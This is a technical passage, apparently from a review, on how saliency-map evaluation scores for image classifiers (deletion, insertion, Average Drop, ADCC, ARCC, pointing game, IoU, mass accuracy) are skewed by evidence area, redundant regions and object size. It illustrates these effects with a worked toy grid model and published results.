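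Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as Englebert and colleagues proposed, helps here. A map that ranks both strips first scores 0.90 in both cases, and one that ranks one strip first and the other last scores 0 in both. A fragmented map can still score slightly higher. In the redundant case, a map that ranks one cell from each strip first, then the rest of one strip, then the rest of the other, scores 0.93.

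### How often classifiers have several sufficient regions

The Oregon State group noticed the redundant pattern while developing I-GOS. For some images, a small patch was enough for a confident classification, yet removing the patch did not lower the confidence, so the deletion and insertion curves were not complementary. In a photograph of a school bus, the network's predicted probability was high both for the highlighted part alone and for the image without it.

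To measure how common this is, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each ImageNet photograph into a 7×7 grid and searched for minimal sets of patches sufficient to keep at least 90% of the full image's class probability. Their main classifier was VGGNet, an older convolutional network.

Trying every combination of 49 patches would take far too long, so a beam search started from the patches that a saliency map ranks highest and added more until the sets reached the 90% threshold.

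About 80% of the images had a sufficient set of at most ten patches, or 20% of the image. At the same size, the Grad-CAM and I-GOS maps gave a sufficient set for only about half of the images. With the widest search, 18% of images had two or more sufficient sets with no patch in common. This rose to at least 31% when two sets could share one patch.

Shitole and colleagues also report an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets per image, which doesn't fit these shares. If 79% of images have one set, 15% have two and very few have more, the average should be about 1.2. The later review repeats the figure of about 30% for sets that may share a patch, so the shares seem more reliable than the average.

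*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) introduces MultEX, a search that doesn't depend on a fixed grid. MultEX ranks pixels by causal responsibility and moves a circular window over the ranking. When the model still gives its original top label with only the window visible, MultEX removes the pixels that aren't needed for that label. The paper compares MultEX with the beam search on ResNet-50, allowing no overlap between sets. The percentages below come from its counts for 3,923 ImageNet images and from the shares that Shitole and colleagues report.

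| Search | Network | Condition for a sufficient set | Images with more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search (Shitole and colleagues) | VGGNet | 90% of the full-image probability | 18% |
| Beam search (rerun by Chockler and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 90% of the full-image probability | 30% |
| MultEX | ResNet-50 | Top label, with 90% of the full-image confidence | 48% |
| MultEX | ResNet-50 | Top label, at any confidence | 92% |

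The share depends heavily on the threshold. At 90% confidence, between a fifth and a half of the images have redundant evidence, and better searches find more of it. With no confidence requirement, nearly every image does, but a set can then keep the label even when the model gives that label a very low probability, as in the washbasin example. All four figures also depend on what replaces the hidden patches. In the beam-search study, blurring the patches instead of blackening them let sets of the same size explain more images.

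The alternative sufficient sets aren't always parts of the object. For a photograph that ResNet-50 labelled "tennis racket", MultEX found two sufficient sets that overlapped the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23, and a third on the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. A map that showed only the racket would have a good insertion score but omit the shorts, which are the more worrying reason for the label.

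Image regions often combine in a way that falls between a strict OR and a strict AND. VGGNet labelled one seashore photograph "shopping cart" because a fence resembled one. The fence alone gave that label a probability of 52%, and adding its reflection raised this to more than 83%. The reflection alone wasn't enough. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) measures this kind of behaviour by removing patches from a sufficient set and counting the smaller sets that still keep a fairly high probability. If few do, the network treats the patches like an AND, and if many do, it builds up its answer from parts.

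### What saliency methods miss in AND and OR tasks

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) built 21 small datasets in which they knew the rule, whereas with photographs researchers have to infer it from the network's behaviour. Each input is a short sequence of values that feed into AND, OR and XOR gates, where XOR is true when exactly one input is true. Some extra values never affect the output. They trained small convolutional networks and transformers on these tasks, and their main results cover only networks with 100% accuracy.

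The datasets contain both jointly needed and redundant evidence. An AND gate is true only if all its inputs are true, so its true inputs are jointly needed. One false input is enough to make it false, so several false inputs are redundant. For an OR gate, true inputs are redundant and false inputs are jointly needed.

The reference level is the highest score a map gives to any irrelevant input, meaning one that never matters. A map fails on a sample if an input from a smallest sufficient set scores below this level. A second measure counts all relevant inputs below it, including redundant ones. The table gives both measures averaged over the datasets, with the two output classes weighted equally.

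| Method | Basis | Samples with a needed input missed | Relevant inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 26% | 22% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Gradients and activation maps | 28% | 22% |
| Deconvolution | Backward pass | 32% | 25% |
| DeepLift | Backward pass | 32% | 26% |
| LRP-Rollout | Attention | 35% | 29% |
| Feature Permutation | Altered inputs | 35% | 28% |
| LRP-Transformer | Relevance and attention | 36% | 29% |
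| KernelSHAP | Altered inputs | 45% | 36% |
| LRP | Backward pass | 46% | 39% |
| Grad-CAM | Activation maps | 46% | 39% |
| Attention | Attention | 48% | 43% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Activation maps | 50% | 42% |
| SHAP-IQ | Altered inputs | 52% | 35% |
| LRP-Transformer with a summary input | Relevance and attention | 53% | 44% |

Even the best method missed a needed input in about a quarter of the samples. Many methods did worse when the inputs were jointly needed than when they were redundant, but Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ did worse when the inputs were redundant. All methods did poorly on XOR. These results probably overstate how well the methods perform, because Schwenke and Atzmueller tried three ways of treating negative scores and kept whichever worked best for each method on this kind of error.

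Schwenke and Atzmueller also note that removing the most salient inputs first can penalize a correct map. If the map marks one minimal set of inputs and redundant information remains elsewhere, the output falls slowly. They therefore removed the least salient inputs first, which avoids this penalty. As with insertion, though, this can't show whether a map found every alternative set.

The tasks are far simpler than classifying photographs, and their inputs are independent, unlike neighbouring pixels. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that image classes mostly combine parts (an AND) chosen from many possible parts (an OR), and rarely involve XOR. On the datasets that mix AND and OR gates, Integrated Gradients had the best average rank and KernelSHAP the second best. Their experiments did not test whether that order holds for photographs.

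### Whether one map can represent alternatives

A single map can mark all the alternatives, but it can't show how they combine. KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values, which average a cell's effect on the output over all orders in which the cells could appear. In the two-strip example, the ten evidence cells are interchangeable under either rule and their values add up to the output of 1, so each cell gets 0.1 in both cases. The two maps are therefore identical, although hiding one strip would leave the output unchanged if the strips are redundant and reduce it to zero if both are needed.

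Methods that hide one part of an image at a time can miss redundant evidence altogether. In the redundant model, covering either strip alone changes nothing, so an occlusion map would be blank. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) acknowledge this limit in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* for their own method, which explains classifiers of very large images such as microscope slides. The method hides large squares and subdivides only those whose removal noticeably changes the output, so it may never subdivide squares that contain redundant evidence.

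A score for the pair of regions would separate the two cases. If f(A), f(B) and f(A, B) are the outputs with only the named strips visible, and f(∅) is the output with neither, the interaction is

f(A, B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(∅)

This equals 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for redundant strips and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for jointly needed ones. A negative value means that the regions' contributions overlap, and a positive value means that the regions contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions. Schwenke and Atzmueller recommend scores for pairs of inputs for this reason. But they argue that a simple explanation of an XOR over n inputs needs scores for groups of n, so pairs are not always enough.

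Shitole and colleagues instead display the alternatives in a structured attention graph. The top of the graph shows up to three sufficient sets that differ as much as possible. Below each set are versions of it with one patch removed, along with the classifier's confidence for each, so a viewer can see which patches matter and when.

In a test of the display, 60 engineering students in three groups each saw ten photographs, with two differently occluded versions of each, and predicted which version the classifier would label more confidently. Students with the graph got 8.6 of 10 right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS maps, 5.3 for Grad-CAM maps and 5 expected from guessing.

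The Oregon State review reports the improvement as 57% to 86%, with students who had the graph taking 70% longer. An earlier version without interactive highlighting had not improved accuracy. In a follow-up with 40 more students, removing either the highlighting or the graph structure lowered the scores, so a plain list of sufficient sets didn't help as much. The task also suits the graph, which shows the classifier's confidence on partly hidden images, and the review describes the test images as having multiple explanations. The study therefore shows that single heatmaps are poor guides to the classifier's predictions when parts of such images are hidden, but it doesn't establish how much the graph would help on typical images.

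Some models have too many alternative sufficient sets to display. Chockler and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs yes when at least half of the pixels are green. For an all-green image, any half of the pixels is a minimal sufficient set, which gives about 10²⁹ sets on a 100-cell grid. A map with equal values everywhere is a fair summary of that evidence. Deletion and insertion both give 0.505 for every order of the cells, so neither test can distinguish one map from another. The normalised deletion score is undefined because the best order scores no better than a random one.

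## Scores that keep only the highlighted part, and penalties for highlighting too much

Deletion and insertion alter an image many times and use only how a map ranks its cells. Another family of scores takes less computation because it alters the image once, using the map itself as the mask. The map's values therefore matter, and the highlighted area affects the score directly. Highlighting more almost never worsens the oldest of these scores.

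### Average Drop and increase in confidence

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, proposed two such scores along with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. It weights the gradient separately at each position, so that the map covers whole objects and several objects of the same class. The test multiplies every pixel of the image by the map's value at that pixel, usually after rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1, and runs the model on the result. If Yᵢ is the model's confidence in its class on the full image i and Oᵢ its confidence on the masked image, then over N images

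Average Drop = (100/N) × Σᵢ max(0, Yᵢ − Oᵢ)/Yᵢ

A lower value is better. The maximum sets the drop to zero when masking raises the confidence. The companion score, increase in confidence, is the percentage of images where Oᵢ is greater than Yᵢ, and a higher value is better.

The denominator is the confidence on the full image. A footnote in the original paper confirms this by counting a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 as a drop of 50%. Domeniconi and colleagues instead print the masked-image confidence in the denominator, which would make the same fall a drop of 100% and a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 a drop of 700%. This is probably a misprint, because they later subtract the drop from 1 in a composite score, which only works if the drop can't exceed 100%.

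*Multi-Head Explainer* (2025) uses "Average Drop" for the opposite operation: it removes the salient region and measures the fall in confidence, so a good map should have a high value. Comparing Average Drop figures between papers therefore requires checking which part of the image each test kept.

On the 100-cell grid, suppose again that the model's output equals the share of the evidence still visible, and that a half-dimmed cell counts as half visible. Average Drop is then 1 minus the map's mean value over the evidence cells, and the map's values elsewhere don't affect it. If the evidence has ten cells, a map that highlights exactly those ten and a map that highlights all 100 both have a drop of 0%. A map that highlights five of the ten and nothing else has a drop of 50%.

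The expected drop for a random map also depends on how much it highlights. A map that highlights 20 cells at random keeps, on average, a fifth of the evidence and has a drop of 80%, whether the evidence is small or large. With 60 random cells, the average drop is 40%. A broad map can therefore score better than a narrow one without locating the evidence any more accurately. The best possible score also depends on the evidence area. For a map of 20 cells, the lowest possible drop is 0% at a = 0.1 but 67% at a = 0.6.

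On ImageNet photographs with the VGG-16 network, Grad-CAM++ had a lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM (36.84% against 46.56%). Chattopadhyay and colleagues took this as evidence that Grad-CAM++ captures more of what the model uses. It may, but Grad-CAM++ also aims to cover objects more fully, and some of its advantage could come from the extra area alone. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with annotated objects, Grad-CAM++ again had the lower drop (19.53% against 28.54%), but Grad-CAM had the better increase in confidence (21.43% against 18.96%).

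### A map of ones

A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so its Average Drop is zero, the best possible score, even though the map explains nothing. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this problem in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with "Fake-CAM", a map that is 1 everywhere except for a single zero in the top-left corner.

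Fake-CAM's map has a zero in one corner, which matters for the increase in confidence. This score counts only strict increases, so a map of all ones, which leaves the confidence unchanged on every image, would get 0%. Blanking one corner changes the output slightly, and the confidence rises on a little under half of the images. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15% and an increase in confidence of 45.51%, compared with 26.13% and 24.75% for Score-CAM, the best genuine method.

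Fake-CAM had the lowest drop on all six networks. Poppi and colleagues write that it also had the best increase on all six, but in their results Score-CAM did better on ResNet-101 (47.93% against 43.98%) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70% against 42.43%). These exceptions don't weaken their criticism, because a score on which a constant map comes close to the best method doesn't measure how well a map explains a prediction.

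The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes Average Drop and increase in confidence as widely used in papers that follow Score-CAM.

### ADCC: a penalty for the mean value of the map

Poppi and colleagues proposed ADCC, which combines Average Drop with two other quantities. Complexity is the mean value of the map after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. (The paper writes it as the sum of the absolute values, but the sum has to be divided by the number of pixels for the formula below to work.) For a map of only zeros and ones, complexity is simply the highlighted area. Coherency measures whether a method gives the same map again when it explains the masked image. It is the correlation between the two maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three, each arranged so that higher is better:

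ADCC = 3 / [1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop)]

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it falls towards zero when any of its parts does. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no drop, but its complexity is 100%, so its ADCC is 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 100.

The penalty also applies to correct maps. Take a binary map that highlights exactly the evidence, with no drop and full coherency. Its complexity is a, so its score is

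ADCC = 3 / [2 + 1/(1 − a)]

This gives 0.96 at a = 0.1 and 0.67 at a = 0.6. In the second case, a correct map loses a third of the score only because the evidence is large.

In the toy model, once the evidence covers more than about 38% of the image, leaving out part of it raises a map's ADCC. Below that, highlighting all the evidence gives the highest score. Suppose a map highlights a share h of the image, all of it inside the evidence. Its drop is 1 − h/a, and with full coherency its ADCC is 3/[1 + 1/(1 − h) + a/h], which is largest at h = √a/(1 + √a). At a = 0.6 the best map has 44 cells and scores 0.72, while the map of all 60 evidence cells scores 0.67.

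Redundant regions make the incentive stronger. If the large evidence consists of two bands of 30 cells and either one is enough for the prediction, a map that highlights only one band has no drop and gets an ADCC of 0.88, while a map that correctly highlights both gets 0.67.

Poppi and colleagues report the three parts for several methods on the same images. Their results for two of the six networks show that the area penalty can decide the ranking.

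| Method | VGG-16: drop | VGG-16: complexity | VGG-16: ADCC | ResNeXt-101: drop | ResNeXt-101: complexity | ResNeXt-101: ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 100.00 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 15.65 | 53.52 | 24.12 | 25.45 | 77.62 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 26.33 | 75.65 | 9.74 | 46.27 | 74.61 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 20.27 | 81.66 | 5.37 | 46.83 | 75.60 |

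On VGG-16, Score-CAM has both a lower drop and a lower complexity than Grad-CAM++, so extra area can't explain its advantage. Grad-CAM++ has a lower drop than Grad-CAM, but its map has a much higher mean value, so the source of its advantage is unclear. On ResNeXt-101, Grad-CAM has the best ADCC even though its drop is more than four times that of Score-CAM, because its map has about half the mean value. Whether Grad-CAM should rank first depends on how much of each image the network used. If the evidence typically covers 45% of the image, Score-CAM's maps are the right size and Grad-CAM's leave out half of the evidence. ADCC has no term for the size of the evidence, so it can't distinguish this case from one where the evidence covers less of the image.

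Grad-CAM's drop on VGG-16 is 66.42% here and 46.56% in the paper that introduced the score, although both used ImageNet validation images. Differences in preprocessing or in how each group rescaled the maps could explain the gap, so it is safest to compare these percentages only within one study.

The published ADCC values match the harmonic mean of the averaged columns, not an average of per-image scores. On a benchmark with equal numbers of images at a = 0.1 and a = 0.6, perfect maps would score 0.85 this way and 0.82 as an average over images. The difference is small, but averaging the columns first hides which images were penalized.

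ADCC also has a high chance level, so a score of 45 out of 100 does not mean a map is half right. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) includes a control called RandomCAM, which combines a network's activation maps with random weights. It scored 45.36 with ResNet-18 and 48.77 with ResNet-50, against 75.34 and 77.20 for Grad-CAM++. RandomCAM's drops were large, at 71% and 67%, but its complexity was only about 20%, and low complexity raises the harmonic mean.

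### Trivial maps, and ARCC

Domeniconi and colleagues looked for an uninformative map that would score well on ADCC. The map of ones scores poorly because of its complexity, so they tried a value halfway between 0 and 1. They tested three trivial maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks: the convolutional networks ResNet-18, VGG-11 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, and the transformer Swin-Tiny. The first map gave every pixel a random value between 0 and 1. The second was 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1, and the third was 1 everywhere except for one pixel at 0. These exceptions keep the maps unchanged when the evaluation rescales them to run from 0 to 1.

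The half-valued map scored about as well as genuine methods on both Average Drop and ADCC. This can happen because the map only dims the image, and a network may recognise a dimmed photograph almost as well as the original. If dimming did not reduce confidence at all, the map would have no drop, full coherency (because it is the same for every image) and a complexity of 0.5. Its ADCC would then be 0.75, compared with 0.67 for a perfect binary map at a = 0.6. Under this assumption, the half-valued map scores higher than a perfect binary map whenever the evidence covers more than half of the image.

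ROAD and a new composite, ARCC, gave all three trivial maps low scores. ARCC replaces the Average Drop term of ADCC with ROAD, the difference between removing the least and the most salient pixels:

ARCC = 3 / [1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/ROAD]

A constant map has no meaningful order of cells, so its ROAD score is close to zero, which lowers the harmonic mean. ROAD can be negative when the map's order is worse than random, and the harmonic mean then needs an extra rule to give a sensible result.

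Unlike ROAD alone, ARCC depends on the map's values. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of one Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which keeps the ranking of the pixels but lifts the low values towards 1. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. If coherency was close to 1 in both cases, this fall implies that the map's mean value rose from about 0.17 to 0.58.

ARCC fixes the problem of constant maps but penalizes large evidence more heavily. In the toy model, a perfect map has a four-point ROAD score of 1.0 at a = 0.1 and 0.5 at a = 0.6. Its ARCC is 0.96 for the small evidence and 0.55 for the large, compared with 0.67 for the large under ADCC. The larger area lowers ARCC through both complexity and ROAD.

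### Scores that divide by area

An earlier way to discourage large maps was to compare the area directly with the classifier's confidence. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, draw the tightest rectangle that contains the entire salient region, crop the image to it, stretch the crop to the size the classifier expects, and read off the probability p of the class. Their saliency metric is

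s = log(max(area, 0.05)) − log(p)

where area is the rectangle's share of the image. Lower is better. They crop the image because a mask can contain fine patterns that change the prediction by themselves, which a plain rectangle can't. The floor of 0.05 keeps the logarithm from running to extreme values for tiny crops.

Apart from the floor, s is the logarithm of the ratio of area to probability, so halving both leaves the score unchanged. A crop of half the image with p = 0.9 scores −0.59, while a crop of a tenth of the image with p = 0.2 scores −0.69, which is better even though the classifier is much less confident.

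The score depends on where the regions are because it uses a rectangle. With natural logarithms and p = 1, a correct map of ten evidence cells in one block scores log 0.1 = −2.30. If the same ten cells form two strips in opposite corners, the rectangle covers the whole image and the score is 0, the same as for a map that highlights everything. If the two strips are redundant, a map that leaves one out scores −3.00, the lowest possible score at p = 1 with the floor.

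*Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) raises a related objection: the metric penalises a map that covers a whole dog compared with one that covers only its face, since the face is enough to classify the image. The objection is right if the classifier uses the whole dog, but if it uses only the face, the smaller map is more accurate and the penalty is deserved.

Classifiers can differ in how much of the same photograph they need to see. Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate masking model for each of three classifiers. The masks for AlexNet, the oldest and weakest of the three, were slightly larger than those for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and Dabkowski and Gal suggest that AlexNet may need more evidence. If so, a penalty on area would give AlexNet's maps worse scores because of the network, even if the maps had no faults.

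Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, divide by area without any logarithm. Their Compact Activation Score is

ξ = C × (number of cells in the feature map) / (number of non-zero cells in the saliency map)

where C compares the activation inside the saliency map with a normalised total for the whole feature map. If C is the share of the total that the map captures, then ξ is that share divided by the highlighted area. A perfect map scores 10 at a = 0.1 and 1.7 at a = 0.6.

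Dividing by area also means that a map can score well without highlighting all of the evidence. When ten evidence cells contribute equally, a map of one of them captures a tenth of the total in a hundredth of the image and scores 10, the same as a map of all ten. When the contributions are unequal, a map of only the strongest cell scores highest. If area is measured by counting non-zero cells, a map with tiny positive values everywhere counts as covering the whole image.

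Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers of bird species and dog breeds. For birds with ResNet-50, their own method had a Compact Activation Score of 9.53, against 4.58 for Grad-CAM, and was also ahead on insertion and deletion. With VGG-16, the ranking depended on the score. FG-CAM had the best insertion score, 39.26 against 34.25 for their method, but a lower Compact Activation Score, 6.45 against 8.96.

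The next table gives the score of a perfect map under each formula. The first three rows use the toy model, the saliency metric uses a crop with p = 1, and the last row uses C = 1. The two small strips are in opposite corners.

| Score of a perfect map | a = 0.1, one block | a = 0.1, two strips | a = 0.6, one band | a = 0.6, two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
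| ADCC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ARCC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Saliency metric (lower is better) | −2.30 | 0 | −0.51 | 0 |
| Compact Activation Score | 10 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Only Average Drop gives all four maps the same score, and it gives that score to a map of ones as well.

### Comparing maps at a fixed area

An evaluation can hold area constant instead of penalising it. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) does this to fix a problem with Fong and Vedaldi's earlier masks. The search for those masks optimised a weighted sum of the model's output, a penalty on area and a penalty on roughness. Different weights gave different masks, and there was no principled way to choose between them.

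The later method fixes the mask's area as a share of the image, then searches for the smooth mask of that area that keeps the model's output highest when everything outside it is blurred. Repeating the search for several areas gives the smallest area that keeps the output above a chosen level, such as the output on the full image. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher output than the whole photograph.

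This smallest area estimates the evidence area, in the sense of a sufficient region, for one image and one network. The estimate is coarse because the standard search tries only six areas: 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image. If the network needs 25% of the image, the search returns 40%.

Fong and colleagues also checked whether the output rises steadily as the mask grows to the smallest sufficient area. It did for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, and they conclude that networks mostly accumulate evidence as more of it becomes visible. If they used the same six areas, the check is weak for images where a small area is sufficient. When a 10% mask is sufficient, only the 5% mask is smaller, and there is nothing to compare it with.

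Fixing the area means that someone has to choose it. Fong and colleagues needed a map with a single highest point for one of their tests, so they added up masks of several areas and smoothed the sum. They used areas of 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% for PASCAL VOC, and 1.8%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, because its objects are smaller. This adjustment is sensible, but it relies on the typical size of annotated objects, which can differ from the area of the evidence. It also applies the same areas to every image in a collection, regardless of object size.

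In the toy model, when the highlighted area is fixed at 20 cells, the best map keeps all of the evidence at a = 0.1 and a third of it at a = 0.6. A random map keeps a fifth in both cases. When two methods are compared at the same area on the same images, neither can gain by highlighting more. Averages over images with different evidence areas still depend on those areas, as they do for deletion and insertion.

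Plotting the model's output at many areas avoids having to choose one. In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) make such a plot for a method that describes the highlighted region by its outline. The outline is a smooth closed curve around a movable centre, so the region is always connected. The search adjusts the outline so that the part of the image inside it preserves the model's internal representation of the image and the part outside does not. For the plot, they optimise a separate outline for each of several target areas from 10% to 70% and show the result of keeping or deleting the region, with randomly placed circles as the baseline.

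Random circles of the same size help show how much of the output comes from area alone. In the toy model, a random region of area h keeps, on average, a share h of the evidence, while the best region keeps h/a until that share reaches 1. The gap between the two is widest when h = a, where it equals 1 − a, or 0.9 for the small evidence and 0.4 for the large. Because this maximum depends on a, a fair comparison between images would have to divide each gap by its maximum.

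The curve resembles an insertion curve, but insertion adds cells to those already restored. Here each area has its own optimised region, which doesn't have to contain the smaller ones. If an image has two redundant regions, for example, the best small region and the best larger one could lie on different parts of it.

A single outline can't enclose evidence in two distant places without covering the space between them. Karimzadeh and colleagues therefore also optimise several outlines at once, and show examples with two and four. The user has to choose the number beforehand, and in one of the four-outline examples, the outlines miss some of the salient objects. The method also favours rounded shapes, so it fits long, thin objects poorly even with several outlines.

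### A compact map with a 97% drop

Area and faithfulness are hard to separate in the results of *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026). They trained a small network that recognises 38 hand signs with 96.37% accuracy, and compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on 200 test images. The Grad-CAM++ maps were compact and stayed close to the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond.

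| Score | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.888 | 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 53.71% | 97.40% | not reported |
| Increase in confidence (higher is better) | 7.50% | 0.50% | not reported |

Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the sharper maps are less faithful. They think the network combines evidence from the whole hand, so a mask limited to the fingers removes context that the network uses.

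Deletion and insertion ignore how concentrated a map's values are. Grad-CAM beats Grad-CAM++ on both, which supports part of this conclusion, but the gap is much smaller than on Average Drop. Grad-CAM++ achieves 78% of Grad-CAM's improvement over a random order on deletion and 60% on insertion, whereas its Average Drop of 97.40% is about what a blank image would give.

The comparison has no chance level for Average Drop, the score for which highlighted area matters most. A compact mask placed at random might also lose nearly all of the network's confidence. So might a correctly placed one, if the network has never seen a few fingers on a black background. A simple control would raise the Grad-CAM++ values to a power below 1 until their mean matched that of the Grad-CAM map. This would not change the order of the pixels, so the deletion and insertion scores would stay the same. If Average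 Drop then fell to near 54%, most of the gap would have come from area.

Other results also suggest that area has a large effect on drop. On 3,000 sports videos, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the reverse ranking, with a drop of 95.26% for Grad-CAM and 59.79% for Grad-CAM++. On all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested, Grad-CAM++ had the higher complexity and the lower drop. In the sign-language study, Grad-CAM++ had the more compact maps and the higher drop.

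## Comparing maps with annotated objects: the effect of object size and number

Localisation scores need an annotated object but no further runs of the model, so they take little compute. They are also easy to interpret, but an uninformative map scores higher when the object is larger, and some of these scores reach their maximum even when the map highlights only one of several objects. In this section, a is the annotated object's share of the image, which may differ from the share the model relies on.

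### The scores

Let M be the set of cells inside the object and mᵢ the map's value at cell i, with no negative values. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest cell lies in M. Over a set of images,

Pointing game = hits / (hits + misses)

Intersection over union (IoU) needs a rule, such as a threshold, that turns the map into a set H of highlighted cells. It divides the overlap between H and M by the area that they cover together:

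IoU = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the object:

Mass accuracy = (Σ mᵢ over the cells in M) / (Σ mᵢ over all cells)

Relevance rank accuracy takes the K highest cells, where K is the number of cells in the object, and counts how many of them lie inside it:

Rank accuracy = |top K cells ∩ M| / K

Top-k intersection uses the previous formula with a fixed K. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which proposes a family of backward-pass saliency methods, uses K = 1,000 on images of 224×224 pixels, or 2% of each image. An object that covers 0.5% of such an image has about 250 pixels, so even a perfect map can't score above about 0.25.

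The same paper reports mass accuracy under the name "attribution localization". It uses absolute values, so evidence against a class also counts as mass, and it uses pixel outlines because a box also gives credit for the background inside it.

### Chance levels and a correction

If a map's values are random, its highest cell falls inside the object with probability a, because it is equally likely to be any cell in the image. Each of the top K cells falls inside the object with the same probability, and the object contains, on average, a share a of the map's total value. The chance level of the pointing game, mass accuracy and rank accuracy is therefore a.

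IoU differs slightly because it depends on the highlighted area. For an object that covers a share a of the image, a random map that highlights a share h has an IoU of about ha/(h + a − ha). This rises with h and reaches a when the map highlights everything. On the 100-cell grid, a random map that highlights 20 cells gets about 0.07 for an object of 10 cells and 0.18 for an object of 60. A map that highlights the whole image gets 0.10 and 0.60.

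The rescaling used earlier for deletion scores works here too, with a as the uninformative score and 1 as the best:

corrected score = (s − a)/(1 − a)

A raw score of 0.7 becomes 0.67 when a = 0.1 and 0.25 when a = 0.6. For IoU, an adjusted score of zero means the map does no better than highlighting everything, and a small random map gets a negative score.

The correction matters most when scores are averaged over objects of different sizes. On the earlier mixed benchmark, with half the images at a = 0.1 and half at a = 0.6, a method that is perfect on the small objects and random on the large ones has a mean mass accuracy of 0.80, while a method with the opposite strengths gets 0.55. Correcting each image's score before averaging gives both methods 0.5.

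Correcting each image separately makes the pointing game score noisy, because each image is either a hit or a miss. A hit becomes 1, but a miss becomes −0.11 at a = 0.1 and −1.5 at a = 0.6, so a few misses on large objects can dominate the mean. Summing the raw scores and the chance levels over all images before dividing is steadier, but gives small objects more weight. With this version, the two methods above would score 0.69 and 0.31.

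### What the correction leaves in place

Mass accuracy depends on object size in a second way. Suppose a map of 100 cells has the value 10 in every object cell and 1 in every other cell. The mass accuracy is 100/190 = 0.53 when the object has 10 cells and 600/640 = 0.94 when it has 60. The contrast is the same in both maps, but more of the total value lies in the background when the object is small. After correction, the scores still differ, at 0.47 and 0.84.

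Squaring the values of the first map raises its mass accuracy from 0.53 to 0.92 without changing how the cells rank, so the pointing game and rank accuracy stay at 1. A sharper map can therefore score higher on mass accuracy without locating the object any better.

*Playing the Network Backward* includes such a test on ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier. One of its methods has a temperature setting, and lower values concentrate the backward pass on the strongest connections. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised mass accuracy at every step, from 0.461 to 0.723. The sharpest maps agreed best with the outlines, but they weren't the best guide to what the network used. A removal test, which tracked the class score over the first 20% of removed pixels, gave its best result at a temperature of 0.7, where mass accuracy was only 0.556.

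The same position error also lowers IoU more for small objects. If a map marks a 2×2-cell object with a square of the right size but shifted diagonally by one cell, the two squares share 1 of the 7 cells they cover, an IoU of 0.14. For a 6×6-cell object, the same shift leaves 25 of 47 cells shared, an IoU of 0.53. Many evaluations count an object as found when the IoU is at least 0.5, so they would count the large object as found but not the small one.

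### Classes that fill the image

The problem is most extreme in satellite images. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) examines ten metrics and five saliency methods for classifiers that label satellite and aerial scenes with land-cover classes such as forest or agricultural land. One of its datasets consists of 120×120-pixel images at half a metre per pixel, so each image is 60 metres wide and a single field can fill it.

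If an image has only one class, the outline of that class contains every pixel. All of the top K pixels therefore lie inside it, and top-k intersection is 1 for any map, including a random one. Klotz and colleagues point out that earlier work had described this weakness in the pointing game, and that the more elaborate scores share it. They conclude that localisation metrics are unreliable for classes that cover a large area, and recommend choosing metrics to suit the kind of scene.

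The correction is undefined for an image with a = 1 because it divides zero by zero. Such an image provides no information about localisation, so an evaluation has to leave it out. When a is just below 1, the correction still works but magnifies small differences. At a = 0.95, raw scores of 0.96 and 0.98 become 0.2 and 0.6, and ordinary noise in the maps could produce the original difference of 0.02.

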